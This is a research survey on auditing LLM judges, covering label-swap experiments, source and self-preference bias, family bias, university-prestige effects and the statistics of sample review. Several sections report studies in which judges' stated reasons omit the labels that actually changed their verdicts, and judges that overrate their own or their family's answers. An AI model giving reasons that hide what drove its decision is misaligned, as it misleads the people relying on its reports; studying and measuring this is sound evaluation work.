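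In 2023, Zheng and colleagues published an example to show how explanations make a judge's output easier to interpret. The models were asked what happens when the US Federal Reserve buys bonds, then asked for three examples of how this affects daily life. LLaMA-13B repeated itself about the money supply, while Vicuna-13B gave three proper examples, on interest rates, inflation and employment. GPT-4 preferred Vicuna's answer and called it "relevant and accurate". But Vicuna wrote that the purchases may push up rates on mortgages and car loans, when in fact they raise bond prices and tend to lower interest rates. Most people would still choose Vicuna's answer, so the verdict would count as an agreement, but someone who wanted GPT-4 to check economics homework would need to know about the error.

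Reading individual judgments also helps evaluators decide what to fix. When GPT-4 got the total price of ten books wrong, the appropriate fix was to give it a reference solution. A one-line program could have caught Prometheus 2's false statement that a story contained the words "sailors" and "boat". *The Stability Trap* (2026), a study of judges that check whether a text follows instructions, recommends using code to check everything it can verify and LLM judges only for questions of meaning.

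It helps if people write down their reasons too. *Set up a basic judge model (part 2)*, a Google guide on Chrome for Developers, gives a short rationale with each human label. In one entry, the motto "Experiencing the prehistoric era" for a children's brand fails because, although on theme, it is too formal for kids. A judge that failed the same motto for being off theme would match the human label despite misapplying the rubric.

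### The labellers who reconsidered

When a person and an LLM judge disagree, sometimes the person made the mistake. When a labeller's vote on MT-Bench differed from GPT-4's, Zheng and colleagues showed the labeller GPT-4's judgment. The labellers found it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%.

Zheng and colleagues take this as a sign that GPT-4 can help people judge better. Each labeller had at least 20 two-turn conversations to compare, and could easily have missed a wrong step or an ignored instruction. If so, the original agreement rates understate how good GPT-4 was. If labellers switched to GPT-4's choice in 34% of the disagreements, first-turn agreement would rise from 66% to about 78% with ties included, and from 85% to about 90% without them.

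The figures would be the same if GPT-4 were merely persuasive. On the question about Japanese business etiquette, it defended opposite verdicts in almost the same words. A labeller who was unsure which of two similar answers was better might have accepted either explanation. Calling a judgment reasonable is also a weak endorsement, since in at least 41% of cases the labellers did so but kept their own vote.

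To separate the two explanations, the researchers would need a control group that read an equally fluent argument for the answer GPT-4 had rejected. If about as many people in that group changed their votes, the 34% would mostly measure persuasion. Questions with a known correct answer would be better still, because the researchers could count how many changes were improvements. Zheng and colleagues report neither test.

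People in the study voted before they saw GPT-4's reasons. This is a sensible rule for any review, because a reviewer who reads the judge's verdict first no longer gives an independent opinion. For the same reason, evaluators should calculate agreement from the first votes and report any revisions separately.

### One verdict, fifty verdicts

A reader can show that a particular verdict is wrong, but will struggle to show that it is biased. Suppose the judge picks the longer answer, or the one from the better-known developer. A fair judge would often do the same, because longer answers are sometimes more complete and well-known developers often have better models. The judge will probably give completeness as a reason whether or not it is biased.

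One verdict reveals little about whether a judge is biased. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a fair judge would choose the longer answer in 60% of a certain kind of pair, and a biased judge in 75%. If an auditor initially thinks the two are equally likely, seeing one verdict for the longer answer raises the probability of bias from 50% to only 56%. If the judge picks the longer answer in 38 of 50 pairs, the odds of bias rise to about 17 to 1. This calculation depends on knowing the fair rate, which in practice requires human labels.

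If a reviewer reads 50 randomly chosen decisions and finds no fault, the judge's true fault rate could still be about 6%, since a judge with that rate would produce 50 faultless decisions one time in 20. By the same standard, ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 faultless decisions. These figures assume that the reviewer catches every fault. If the reviewer catches only half, finding no fault in 50 decisions is compatible with a fault rate of nearly 12%.

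Fifty decisions also contain few examples of anything rare. If 5% of the pairs are about law, a random 50 will include two or three on average, and about one sample in 13 will include none. Reviewers can find faults faster by choosing legal questions, or pairs on which the verdict changed with the order of the answers, but the share of faults in such a sample can't be used to estimate the share in the whole set.

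### Labels that move the verdict and not the reasons

If a judge's stated reasons revealed what influenced its decisions, an auditor could search them for words like "longer" or "expert" instead of collecting samples this large. *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) tested whether this would work by attaching invented labels to answers and looking for those labels in the judge's reasons.

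They used 100 pairs of answers to factual questions from a Reddit forum called "Explain Like I'm Five" and 100 pairs of short stories from LitBench, a creative-writing benchmark. Each prompt ended with a sentence about each text, for example that Response 1 came from a human author and Response 2 from an LLM. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash then had to choose a text and give a brief reason. The researchers swapped the two labels, left the texts where they were and ran the prompt again, with the models' random variation turned down to zero. These are the shares of pairs on which the judge chose the first text, before and after the swap:

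| Labels on first and second text | GPT-4o, questions | Gemini, questions | GPT-4o, stories | Gemini, stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New (2025) and old (1950) | 72% → 42% | 58% → 42% | 77% → 61% | 77% → 73% |
| Human and LLM | 45% → 41% | 56% → 50% | 78% → 62% | 83% → 61% |
| Human and unknown source | 54% → 47% | 51% → 48% | 78% → 64% | 85% → 79% |
| LLM and unknown source | 43% → 39% | 52% → 47% | 72% → 68% | 58% → 53% |

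On the factual questions, GPT-4o chose the first answer 62% of the time when the labels attributed it to an expert and the other answer to an unknown source, and 44% of the time when the labels were swapped. Both models' reasons were about clarity, fluency or completeness, and none mentioned a label.

In a larger follow-up, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, tested six judges on the same two kinds of text, again with 100 pairs of each. They added labels for the author's age (old or young), gender (male or female), ethnicity (Black or white) and education (educated or uneducated). For the stories, the table gives the change in how often the judge chose the first text, in percentage points, and the share of reasons that mentioned the label:

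| Judge | Date: change | Date: mentioned | Human or LLM: change | Human or LLM: mentioned | Education: change | Education: mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 | 0% | 16 | 0% | 8 | 1.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 | 1% | 7 | 0% | 19 | 3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31 | 0% | 45 | 1.5% | 35 | 6.5% |
| Qwen3 235B | 29 | 5% | 25 | 0% | 74 | 13% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 | 0% | 25 | 0% | 65 | 1.5% |
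| Llama 3 70B | 14 | 0% | 11 | 0% | 46 | 5.5% |

All these changes favour the text labelled as new, human or educated. Claude 3 Haiku never mentioned a date, but a change of 71 points means that it reversed at least 71 of its 100 verdicts when the dates were swapped.

Age labels had a smaller effect, which favoured older authors. Claude 3 Haiku's results, for example, shifted by 29 points on stories and 21 on factual questions. The author's age never appeared in the judges' reasons for the stories. On the factual questions, it appeared only in reasons from Gemma and Llama, in about 8% of them. Gender labels moved the results by 6 points at most, in no consistent direction, and gender never appeared in the reasons. The shifts for ethnicity were also small and mixed.

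Two judges mentioned the labels more often in their reasons on the factual questions. The date appeared in 46% of Gemma's reasons and 57% of Qwen's, yet the judges still shifted by 37 and 32 points. The author's education appeared in 58% and 76%. So a judge can mention a label and still be following it. Frequent mentions can also occur with little or no overall shift. Ethnicity appeared in 25% of Gemma's reasons on the factual questions and 46% of Qwen's, while their overall shifts were 0 and −3 points.

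Zhao and colleagues found a similar gap in newer models when they searched judges' reasons for words about citations. Judges that chose an answer with citations usually described it as better supported or easier to verify. But judges sometimes mentioned the citations and then declared a tie. The researchers distinguish noticing a feature from using it, and a keyword search can show only that a judge noticed the citations.

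### How much the label studies prove

The two papers define their main measure as the share of verdicts that change when the labels are swapped, but their tables report the difference between the two rates at which the judge chose the first text. Some of the values for gender and ethnicity are negative, which a share can't be.

The difference is a net figure, so changes in opposite directions cancel out. If 20 verdicts move toward one label and 14 toward the other, 34 verdicts have changed but the difference is only 6. A large difference therefore shows that at least that many verdicts changed, but a small one can hide many changes. Marioriyad and colleagues go too far when they conclude that judges are effectively insensitive to gender labels. Their figures show only that the judges did not favour one gender much overall.

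A shift is also about twice as large as the label's advantage over an even split. GPT-4o's shift on factual questions was 30 points, which means that the answer labelled as new won 65% of the time over both runs, an advantage of 15 points.

Many of the source results are shifts of 6 or 7 points on 100 pairs, which are weak evidence. If a 6-point shift came from exactly six changed verdicts, all toward the same label, McNemar's test gives a probability of about 3% that chance alone would produce a split this uneven. If 13 verdicts changed one way and 7 the other, the shift is still 6 points, but the probability is about 26%. The papers don't give these counts. With six judges, two sets of texts and six kinds of label, a few results would also pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. A shift of more than 20 points passes that threshold however many verdicts changed, so the largest effects of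 date and education are not in doubt.

The evidence for the claimed order of trust (expert, human, LLM, unknown) is weaker. If judges trust "human" more than "LLM", then relabelling a text from human to LLM should lower its share of choices whether it comes first or second. In the 2025 results for Gemini on stories, with the other text labelled "unknown", this relabelling cut the first story's share from 85% to 58% but raised the second story's share from 21% to 47%. The label "LLM" seems mainly to have made Gemini less inclined to choose the first story. GPT-4o's results on factual questions show a weaker form of this pattern. Swapping labels cancels out a fixed position bias, but here the labels seem to have changed the bias.

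A judge can reasonably consider some labels on factual questions. A genetics answer from 1950 is likely to be out of date, and an expert label gives a judge some reason to trust a claim it can't check. Dates did shift the decisions of five of the six judges more on factual questions than on stories. But this doesn't explain why a story should be better for being recent. In both cases, if a judge relies on the date but its stated reasons mention only clarity, those reasons mislead anyone who reads them.

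The required format may have contributed to the labels' absence from the reasons. The judges had to choose first and then give a brief reason, so the reason could not influence the choice. A judge that reasons at length before deciding might mention the labels more often. All six models are also well behind current ones, so the exact rates are a poor guide to how a judge chosen today would behave. Still, the results show that a label's absence from the reasons is not evidence that it had no effect.

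### What a swap test adds

Reading the reasons missed the effect of the labels, and swapping the labels found it. A judge passes a swap test if its verdict $r$ depends only on the texts $X$ and not on the extra information $C$:

$$\Pr(r \mid X, C) = \Pr(r \mid X)$$

*Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) uses this definition to test judges of summaries. In each pair, one summary comes from an LLM and the other from an older program that extracts sentences from the source. The judge sees each pair in five versions: without labels, with true labels, with reversed labels, with a badge that sounds credible but carries no information, and with reversed labels followed by the true ones. Comparing each version with the unlabelled one isolates the effect of the labels, whether or not the judge mentions them.

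They also measure how much the wording of the explanation changes when reversing the labels leaves the verdict the same. A judge might keep choosing summary A but praise different things about it, and someone who tracked only the verdicts would call that judge stable. Explanations also vary from run to run, so an auditor has to compare the change with the difference between two runs without labels. *The Stability Trap* found that even when verdicts were stable, judges gave consistent reasons only 35% to 83% of the time for subjective instructions, compared with over 90% for instructions to extract specific facts.

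Tapwal and colleagues found that false labels and empty badges substantially affected LLM judges' verdicts and explanations. It helped to make the judge first write notes on each summary, with quotations from the source, and then score the summaries using only those notes, which it couldn't edit.

A swap test can explain a single decision, which reading alone can't do. If a judge picks A whenever A has the "expert" label and B whenever B has it, the label decided that verdict. The auditor should run each version several times, since a judge that rates A and B almost equally may change its verdict without any swap.

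But the test covers only the attributes that an auditor chooses to swap. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) examines one that is easy to overlook, a score from an earlier round that stays in the prompt when a judge assesses a revised answer. Swapping the order and the source labels leaves that score in place. Formatting also gets little attention. *Judging the Judges*, a 2026 comparison of ways to reduce bias, measured style biases of 0.10 to 0.76, mostly in favour of text with headings and lists over plain prose. Evaluators routinely swap position, but the position biases in the same tests were 0.04 or less.

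Some attributes are also hard to change in isolation. Researchers can swap the source labels on two answers without altering the text, but doubling an answer's length also changes other things about it.

A swap test also doesn't measure how often the attribute matters in practice. Suppose swapping dates changes 30% of verdicts, but only 5% of the pairs in a real evaluation show a date. If those pairs are equally sensitive, dates affect about 1.5% of the verdicts. Source labels can't affect a judge that never sees them, though the judge may still favour its own model family's style. To estimate the effect on a real win rate, you need pairs from the real evaluation, with the attributes as they occur there.

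### Google's audit guidance

In October 2026, Google warned that LLM judges are "not objective arbiters of truth" and published advice on auditing them. *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes three parts of the audit: repeating the same judgment to see if it is stable, comparing the judge with human experts using a measure corrected for chance, and using several judges instead of one.

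To check stability, a team gives the judge the same output several times and calculates the variance of its scores. Google treats high variance as a sign that the rubric is too ambiguous. Low variance is weaker evidence that the judge is free of problems, because Norman and colleagues found that the two most repeatable judges had the strongest position bias on MT-Bench.

The comparison with experts is meant to catch lenient judges. In the study by Jain and colleagues, for example, 14 judges looked accurate because they accepted almost every comment and few comments were invalid. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, a summary of that research from the National University of Singapore, adds that a high Elo rating does not predict how well a model catches invalid comments. Kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, exposes this kind of leniency but can still miss a bias toward one source.

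Google suggests two ways to use several judges. In one, each judge scores a single criterion, such as accuracy or tone, so that polished writing is less likely to raise the accuracy score. In the other, at least two models assess the same output, and the team looks at where they differ.

Agreement between two models is weaker evidence that a verdict is correct if they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each is wrong on 15% of pairs, with no ties. If their errors are independent, only about 3% of the verdicts they agree on are wrong. If their errors have a correlation of 0.6, about 11% are wrong, which is not much better than the 15% for one judge alone. *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?* (Podkopaev, 2026) recommends giving less weight to judges whose outputs are highly correlated. This helps prevent several near-copies from outvoting a judge that differs from them, but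 it can't reveal an error that every judge on the panel makes.

Google's advice lists among the known biases that judges prefer longer answers, are affected by the order of the answers, and favour related models. But none of the three checks, as Lagonsin describes them, compares the judge's errors across sources or lengths, or swaps one attribute while keeping the content the same. A team could complete all three and still have a judge that gives models from its own family several points too many.

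### What each check can establish

| Check | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Reading one decision | A factual error, an ignored instruction or a misread rubric in that decision | How common the error is, and whether the judge is biased |
| Reading a random sample | A ceiling on the rate of faults the reader can recognise, about 6% after 50 clean decisions | Lower fault rates, rare kinds of question, and mistakes the reader shares with the judge |
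| Reading the judge's reasons | Whether the stated grounds are true of the answers | What actually moved the verdict |
| Showing the reasons to people who disagreed | How often the reasons change people's votes | Whether the new votes are better |
| Repeating the same prompt | How much of the verdict is random | Any bias that recurs on every run |
| Swapping one attribute | That this attribute changes verdicts on the pairs tested | Which verdict is right, the effect of other attributes, and how many real pairs are affected |
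| Overall agreement and kappa | How closely the judge matches people | Which side its errors favour |
| Comparing verdicts with human labels in each subgroup | The direction and size of a group-wise bias, given enough labels | Its cause, and any bias that people share |
| Using several judges | Which verdicts depend on the choice of judge | Errors that all the judges make |

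## Whether judges favour answers by their source

A judge can pick up on an answer's source from a name in the prompt, as in the label experiments by Marioriyad and colleagues, or from traces in the text, such as a model's usual headings, phrasing and order of points. Those traces remain when the name is deleted, so label experiments are weak evidence of how judges treat answers whose source is hidden.

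### A high win rate is not yet a bias

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 clinical questions from practising US physicians. Each model then acted as a judge, ranking all eight answers to every question without seeing who wrote them. Claude Opus 5 placed its own answer above a rival's 99.4% of the time, but the other judges also ranked Opus first, so this figure does not by itself show favouritism. The small model Qwen 3.8 27B placed its own answer above a rival's 18.8% of the time, but it ranked its answers slightly higher than the other judges did.

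A judge's win rate for its own answers therefore reflects both their quality and any favouritism. Zheng and colleagues could not separate the two on MT-Bench. Later researchers have tried to separate them by measuring quality independently or by having different judges compare the same answers.

### Human scores as the measure of quality

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, took the first approach. Nine models from the GPT, Claude, Llama and Mistral families each answered 596 prompts, which gave 5,364 answers. Three trained annotators and the same nine models scored each answer on six qualities, such as helpfulness and completeness. They scored the answers individually rather than comparing them in pairs.

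The researchers then fitted a regression that predicts the score from judge $j$:

$$\text{judge's score} = \alpha + \delta_j + \beta_j S + \gamma_j\,\text{own} + \lambda_F\,\text{family} + \eta_d + \text{error}$$

$S$ is the average human score. $\delta_j$ allows for a judge that is generally lenient, $\beta_j$ for one that responds more or less strongly to quality than people do, and $\eta_d$ adjusts for which quality is being scored. "Own" is 1 if the judge wrote the answer, and "family" is 1 if another model from its family did. Self-bias is $\gamma_j$ and family bias is $\lambda_F$. In the paper's illustration, $\beta_j$ is 0.8 and $\gamma_j$ is 0.25. If people give two answers 0.5 each, the judge gives a rival's answer 0.40 and its own 0.65.

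GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own answers higher than expected from the human scores. Two older Claude models showed almost no self-bias, and Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down, especially on faithfulness to the source text. GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from their families, while Llama and Mistral judges did not.

The effects were small. Spiliopoulou and colleagues compare the self-bias to a difference of 0.02 between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, on a scale where most average scores were between 0.90 and 1. A bias of that size could still change the order of two good models.

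The method depends on the human scores measuring quality well, and the annotators' agreement was low, with an average Krippendorff's alpha of 0.28. If the human scores understate the real difference between a strong model and a weak one, a judge that measures it more accurately will seem biased toward the strong model. This could explain part of the result for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it is a poor explanation for GPT-3.5 Turbo, or for the extra points that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave to the much older Claude v2. The estimates also stayed similar when the researchers replaced the human scores with scores from models outside the families being tested.

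### Changing the judge instead of the answer

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) used four open model families, Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5, both to write answers and to judge them in pairs. Each judge compared every pair of families on 194 prompts, with the answers shown in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgments. If a verdict changed with the order, each answer received half a win.

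The obvious test is to compare a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others. The table shows why this misleads:

| Family | Win rate from its own judge | Average win rate its judge gave the other families | Average win rate from the other three judges | Lift from its own judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 62.0% | 46.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 points |
| Gemma | 54.3% | 48.6% | 45.9% | 8.4 points |
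| Llama | 54.2% | 48.6% | 50.9% | 3.4 points |
| Yi | 49.7% | 50.1% | 42.1% | 7.6 points |

The Qwen judge gave its own family 16 points more than the others, while the Yi judge treated all families about equally. But Qwen's answers were the strongest and Yi's the weakest, and when their verdicts were compared with the other judges' verdicts on the same answers, both judges favoured their own families by the same amount. The average lift was 6.7 points (95% interval 5.3 to 8.4). For scale, Awuni and colleagues note that the median gap between neighbouring models in the top ten of AlpacaEval 2.0, a popular leaderboard, was 1.09 points.

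Even if each judge is better at recognising the merits of its own family's answers, that cannot fully explain the lift. Every comparison has one win to share out, and all four families appear equally often, so their correct win rates must average 50%, whoever decides what is correct. The judges gave their own families an average of 55.1%, so they overrated them by about 5 points on average. The remaining 1.7 points of the lift come from the other judges, which underrated each family because they favoured their own.

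The same calculation gives a larger figure for the newer models in the clinical study. Ansari and colleagues report that the judges ranked their own answers 1.22 positions higher on average than the other judges did. In a list of eight, moving up one position means beating one more of seven rivals, which is worth about 14 points of win rate. This makes it possible to convert their results:

| Model | Win rate by its own ranking | Win rate by the other seven judges' rankings |
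|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.5% | 48% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 93.7% | 62% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 73.7% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.4% | 86% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 30.2% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.8% | 47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.8% | 51% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 18.8% | 14% |

The middle column averages 65%, so these judges overrated their own answers by about 15 points. Someone who used GPT-5.6 Sol as the only judge would conclude that it beats most of its rivals, but the other judges put it slightly below the middle. Physicians have not finished reviewing the answers, so the study can't yet show how much each judge differs from expert opinion.

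These comparisons are inferred from rankings of eight answers, and a judge that sees only two might behave differently. The rankings also allowed no ties, so a judge had to place one of two equally good answers above the other. Removing the scoring rubric made little difference. On a sample of 100 questions judged without it, the average effect was 1.26 positions.

The family study also has weaknesses. Its judges reversed 55.4% of their verdicts when the answers swapped places, far more than the judges in the tests by Norman and colleagues, and Gemma reversed 78.8%. Because a reversed verdict counts as half a win for each side, it can hide a real preference. Among pairs with consistent verdicts, the average lift was 21 points, but these pairs are not representative. Without the Qwen judge, the overall lift fell from 6.7 to 3.7 points. A repeat with smaller judges at full numerical precision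 gave an overall lift of 6.6 points, although the separate results for Qwen and Llama were no longer statistically significant.

### Whether predictable text explains the bias

Judges may prefer answers that resemble what they would have written. Awuni and colleagues tested this by measuring how predictable answers were to each judge, using the probability the judge assigned to each token. On average, judges assigned about twice the probability to tokens in their own family's answers as to tokens in other families' answers.

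The researchers then ran a regression on the log-odds scale, controlling for length, style and the strength of each family. The coefficient for "same family" was 0.299, which would raise a 50% chance of winning to about 57%. When they added the difference in predictability between the two answers, the coefficient fell to 0.116, which would raise a 50% chance to about 53%, but it was still statistically significant.

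This fall of 61% does not explain the bias away, because predictability is not just a sign of quality. Clear, conventional writing may well be both better and easier to predict, but an answer of a given quality can be more predictable to one judge than to another. For 248 pairs on which two human annotators agreed, adding their verdicts to the regression hardly changed the family coefficient, which went from 0.370 to 0.382. It should have dropped if the judges had favoured their own families because the answers were better.

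Predictability is therefore more likely to be part of how the bias works. If a judge gives its own family extra wins because the text is familiar, those wins still distort the ranking. The better measure of that distortion is 0.299, because 0.116 is only the bias that remains between answers that are equally predictable to the judge.

The study does not prove that predictability causes the preference. Some other feature of same-family text could make it both easier to predict and more appealing to the judge. Coefficients from logistic regressions with different variables are also not directly comparable, so 61% is not the share of the bias that predictability causes. Researchers could test for causation by rewriting answers to be more or less predictable without changing their quality.

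If predictability does matter, a shared developer is only a rough guide to which answers a judge will favour. A judge could also favour a model from another company that was trained on the judge's output. This fits the finding by Li and colleagues that judges favoured models trained on the judges' own answers.

### Weak and absent effects with hidden sources

Not every judge favours its own developer's systems. Claude Haiku 4.5 underrated Anthropic's systems in the comparison by Han and Kim. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) reports no family preference for three model families. It subtracts the human scores and the scores from judges outside the family, which leaves effects between −0.035 and 0.028 standard deviations, with p-values of 0.58 or more. By contrast, *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), which covers judges that also take images, found that every model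 favoured its own answers, though GPT-4o did so relatively little.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models favour their own choices when writing style is removed. Ten models each chose 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200, repeated this 30 times, and then scored the 300 selections from 1 to 7. The average self-preference was 0.003 points after controlling for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, and leaving out two judges that gave almost everything similar scores. Some models had seemed strongly biased before these adjustments. Kimi K2.6 scored its own selections 1.09 points higher than the other models' selections, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections highly.

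With all ten judges, the same analysis gave 0.18 points. A version that let self-preference vary by judge found no significant average effect but large differences between judges. Some judges may therefore favour their own selections while others mark theirs down, giving an average of about zero.

Chae and colleagues argue that their result counts against familiarity as a cause, because each model had recognisable habits of selection. But it is weak evidence against the predictability of text as a cause, because every selection used the same prewritten sentences, so no model could make its wording more familiar to itself. The result fits the view that when sources are hidden, judges' preferences for them depend largely on how the answers are written.

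Some apparent self-preference may also come from questions that are too hard for the judge. According to Chae and colleagues, Roytburg and others (2026) attribute almost 90% of measured self-preference to this kind of uncertainty. Better knowledge of the subject could reduce such errors. But the averages of 55% and 65% above are too high whatever the cause, and an evaluator who relies on those judges will get the wrong ranking.

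### The same statement from a person in China

Researchers can test for source bias by keeping a text fixed and changing only the source named in the prompt. Germani and Spitale did this in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025), later published in *Science Advances*. Four models (OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral) wrote 4,800 statements on 24 social and political topics. Each model then rated its agreement with every statement from 0% to 100% under ten conditions, giving 192,000 ratings in total. One condition named no source, and the others named various people or language models.

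Without a source, average agreement was above 90% for every combination of judge and writer. Attributing the statements to "a person from China" lowered agreement for all four judges. DeepSeek's average fell by 6.2 points over the whole set. The effect was larger for statements on international politics:

| Judge | Change in agreement, international politics |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek Reasoner | −24.4 points |
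| Grok 2 | −14.2 points |
| Mistral | −4.5 points (not significant) |
| o3-mini | −2.6 points |

In one example, DeepSeek gave a statement supporting Taiwan's independence 85% when it was attributed to "a person", but 0% when it was attributed to "a person from China". Its explanation was that the view conflicted with the Chinese government's position. Grok 2's score for a statement in favour of public healthcare similarly fell from 95% for "a person" to 0% for "a person from the USA". Germani and Spitale suggest that the models judge whether a view is typical of the named country instead of the statement itself. This fits the examples better than a general hostility to Chinese authors.

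The effect of the author's nationality varied a great deal by topic. It was severe on some questions, but averaging over all topics would make it look modest. There was no visible bias against Chinese authors on the environment, and on the war in Gaza DeepSeek agreed slightly more with them, by 1.2 points. Saying that a language model wrote the statement changed agreement by less than one point for every judge.

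The ratings measure agreement with an opinion, not the quality of an answer. A judge could disagree with a statement and still think it better written than another. The experiment is most relevant to judges that assess political arguments, and much less relevant to judges that compare recipes or code.

### "Your own selection" and "another language model"

Chae and colleagues also tested whether telling a judge that it wrote something affects its scores. For each of the ten judges, they chose 40 pairs of selections, one by the judge and one by another model, that the judge had scored nearly equally without labels. They then showed the judge each selection separately, sometimes labelled as "your own selection" and sometimes as the work of "another language model", with half of the labels false.

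On average, a selection scored 0.43 points higher on the 7-point scale with the "own" label than with the "other" label. The selection's actual source made no significant difference. Six judges raised their scores for "own" and lowered them for "other". Claude Opus 4.7 only raised its scores for "own", by 0.28 points, and GPT-5.5 only lowered its scores for "other", by 0.34.

The effect was weaker on research proposals. The "own" label raised the overall score by 0.20 points on a 10-point scale, but lowered the feasibility score by 0.12 and had no significant effect on expected effectiveness. In Germani and Spitale's experiment, three of the four judges agreed less with statements when told they had written them. Labelling a text as the judge's own can therefore raise or lower its rating, depending on the task.

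Showing a judge real model names may affect it less than telling it directly which answer it wrote. When Ansari and colleagues named the model behind every answer on 200 of their questions, the average self-preference fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 positions. A judge can recognise its own answer from a model name only if it knows its own name, which could explain why the labels did not increase the preference. Systems that ask a model to improve "your previous answer" are closer to the experiment by Chae and colleagues.

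### University names in peer review

Two audits, both first posted in 2025, tested whether an author's university affects how models review scientific papers. In *Justice in Judgment*, Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2025) gave nine models 252 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, attributing each paper in turn to authors at eight highly ranked and eight lower-ranked institutions. The models rated one paper at a time from 1 to 10, so the study's "pairwise win" percentages come from comparing the same paper's ratings under different affiliations, not from showing a model two papers side by side.

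These are three of the results for papers that the conference had accepted:

| Model | Higher rating with the highly ranked institution | Higher rating with the lower-ranked one | Same rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 25.2% | 7.4% | 67.4% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 15.3% | 6.2% | 78.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.7% | 1.1% | 97.2% |

Llama's ratings look almost neutral, but a finer measure shows a consistent lean towards the highly ranked institution. The researchers calculated an average rating, weighting each number from 1 to 10 by the probability the model gave it. On this measure, the highly ranked institution scored higher in 56.8% of comparisons and the lower-ranked one in 27.7%. The lean may still be small, because a difference of 0.01 counts as a win. The results for gender were mixed.

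Some of the effect could also come from nationality or names rather than prestige. Several of the lower-ranked institutions were in Ethiopia, Nigeria, Zimbabwe and Vietnam, and the authors' names matched the country. None of the highly ranked institutions were in those countries.

*Prestige over merit* (Howell, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by pairing universities in the same US state, Harvard with Bridgewater State and Stanford with California State University, Stanislaus. GPT-4o-mini reviewed ten published papers attributed to 40 invented author names, producing 402,500 responses. Its quality scores were about 1% lower for the less prestigious universities when it acted as an editor and 0.6% lower when it acted as a reviewer. As a reviewer, it recommended rejection 7.2% of the time for the less prestigious universities and 6.7% for the more prestigious ones, a barely significant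 difference. Its rejection rates as an editor did not differ significantly.

The two audits are more consistent than they look. In the first, the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o Mini favoured the highly ranked institution was about 9 percentage points larger than the share in which it favoured the lower-ranked one. If every difference in rating was one point, the average rating would change by only 0.09 points on the 10-point scale, or about 1%. An effect this small rarely matters for a clearly good or bad paper, but it can decide a borderline case. In the first audit, 17.5% of the accepted papers fell below Gemini's threshold for acceptance with a lower-ranked institution, compared with 10.3% with a highly ranked one.

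### From scores to pairwise verdicts

Of these studies, only the one by Awuni and colleagues used pairwise comparison throughout, so its lifts apply directly to win rates, at least for similar judges. The rankings in the clinical study apply almost as directly, since each one implies a set of pairwise choices. The other studies scored single answers, so their results show that a judge responds to a source but not how many pairwise verdicts would change.

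The number of verdicts that labels reverse depends mainly on how close the answers are. Suppose a judge picks the answer it scores higher, and an "own" label is worth 0.43 points more than an "other" label. The labels would then reverse the verdict only when the "other" answer would lead by less than 0.43 points without labels. If both answers carry the same label, the effect cancels out.

Pairwise judging could also magnify a weak preference, because pairwise judges rarely declare ties, as Tripathi and colleagues found. Llama's slight preference for highly ranked universities disappears when the model rounds its scores to whole numbers, but it might be enough to decide which of two answers wins. The affiliation studies did not test this, so the effects on pairwise verdicts may not be as small as those on scores. The direct evidence on labels in pairs comes from Marioriyad and colleagues,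 whose judges often changed their verdicts when the labels switched places.

### When hiding names is enough

Hiding names is enough when the source can affect the verdict only through its label. It works well for a nationality or university that appears in a separate field and has no bearing on the question. Evaluators should also check the text, since an answer may mention its author's employer or the model that wrote it. Well-known texts are harder to make anonymous. In the audit by Howell and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini correctly identified who wrote six of the ten papers after the writers' names had been removed, and the researchers had to reword the titles and abstracts to prevent this.

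A University of Zurich press release on idw, a German science news service, recommends asking the same question with and without naming the source. This check measures only the effect of naming the source, so a judge can pass it and still favour answers from a particular source when it isn't named.

When sources are hidden, a better safeguard is a judge from outside the families being compared, or a panel with the same number of judges from each family. An outside judge may still have been trained on output from one of the models being compared, and a balanced panel cancels family preferences only if they are about equally strong. In the clinical study, GPT-5.6 Sol's preference for its own answers was nine times as large as Qwen 3.8 27B's.

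A validation set can reveal source bias only if it records the exact model or author behind each answer, along with the model's developer and family. It should also record the judge, the order of the answers, and everything the prompt said about their sources. The true source and the displayed label need separate columns because the label may be false. An evaluator can then compare each source's win rate from the judge with its win rate from people, and repeat the comparison with a judge from another family.

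The set must also contain enough pairs in which exactly one answer comes from the judge's family. If the judge and people disagree on 15% of those pairs, detecting a 5-point bias with 80% probability takes about 470 of them. The people who label the pairs should not see the sources, because if they trust a famous name as much as the judge does, comparing their verdicts with the judge's will show no bias.

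## Whether a preference for longer answers is an error

A 300-word answer may beat a 100-word one because it covers something the shorter one leaves out, and a judge that picks it for that reason is right. It may also win because it looks thorough, even though half of it is repetition. In that case the judge may still agree with people, who often like answers that look thorough too. Evaluators can hide an answer's source from a judge but not its length, and length carries some information about quality.

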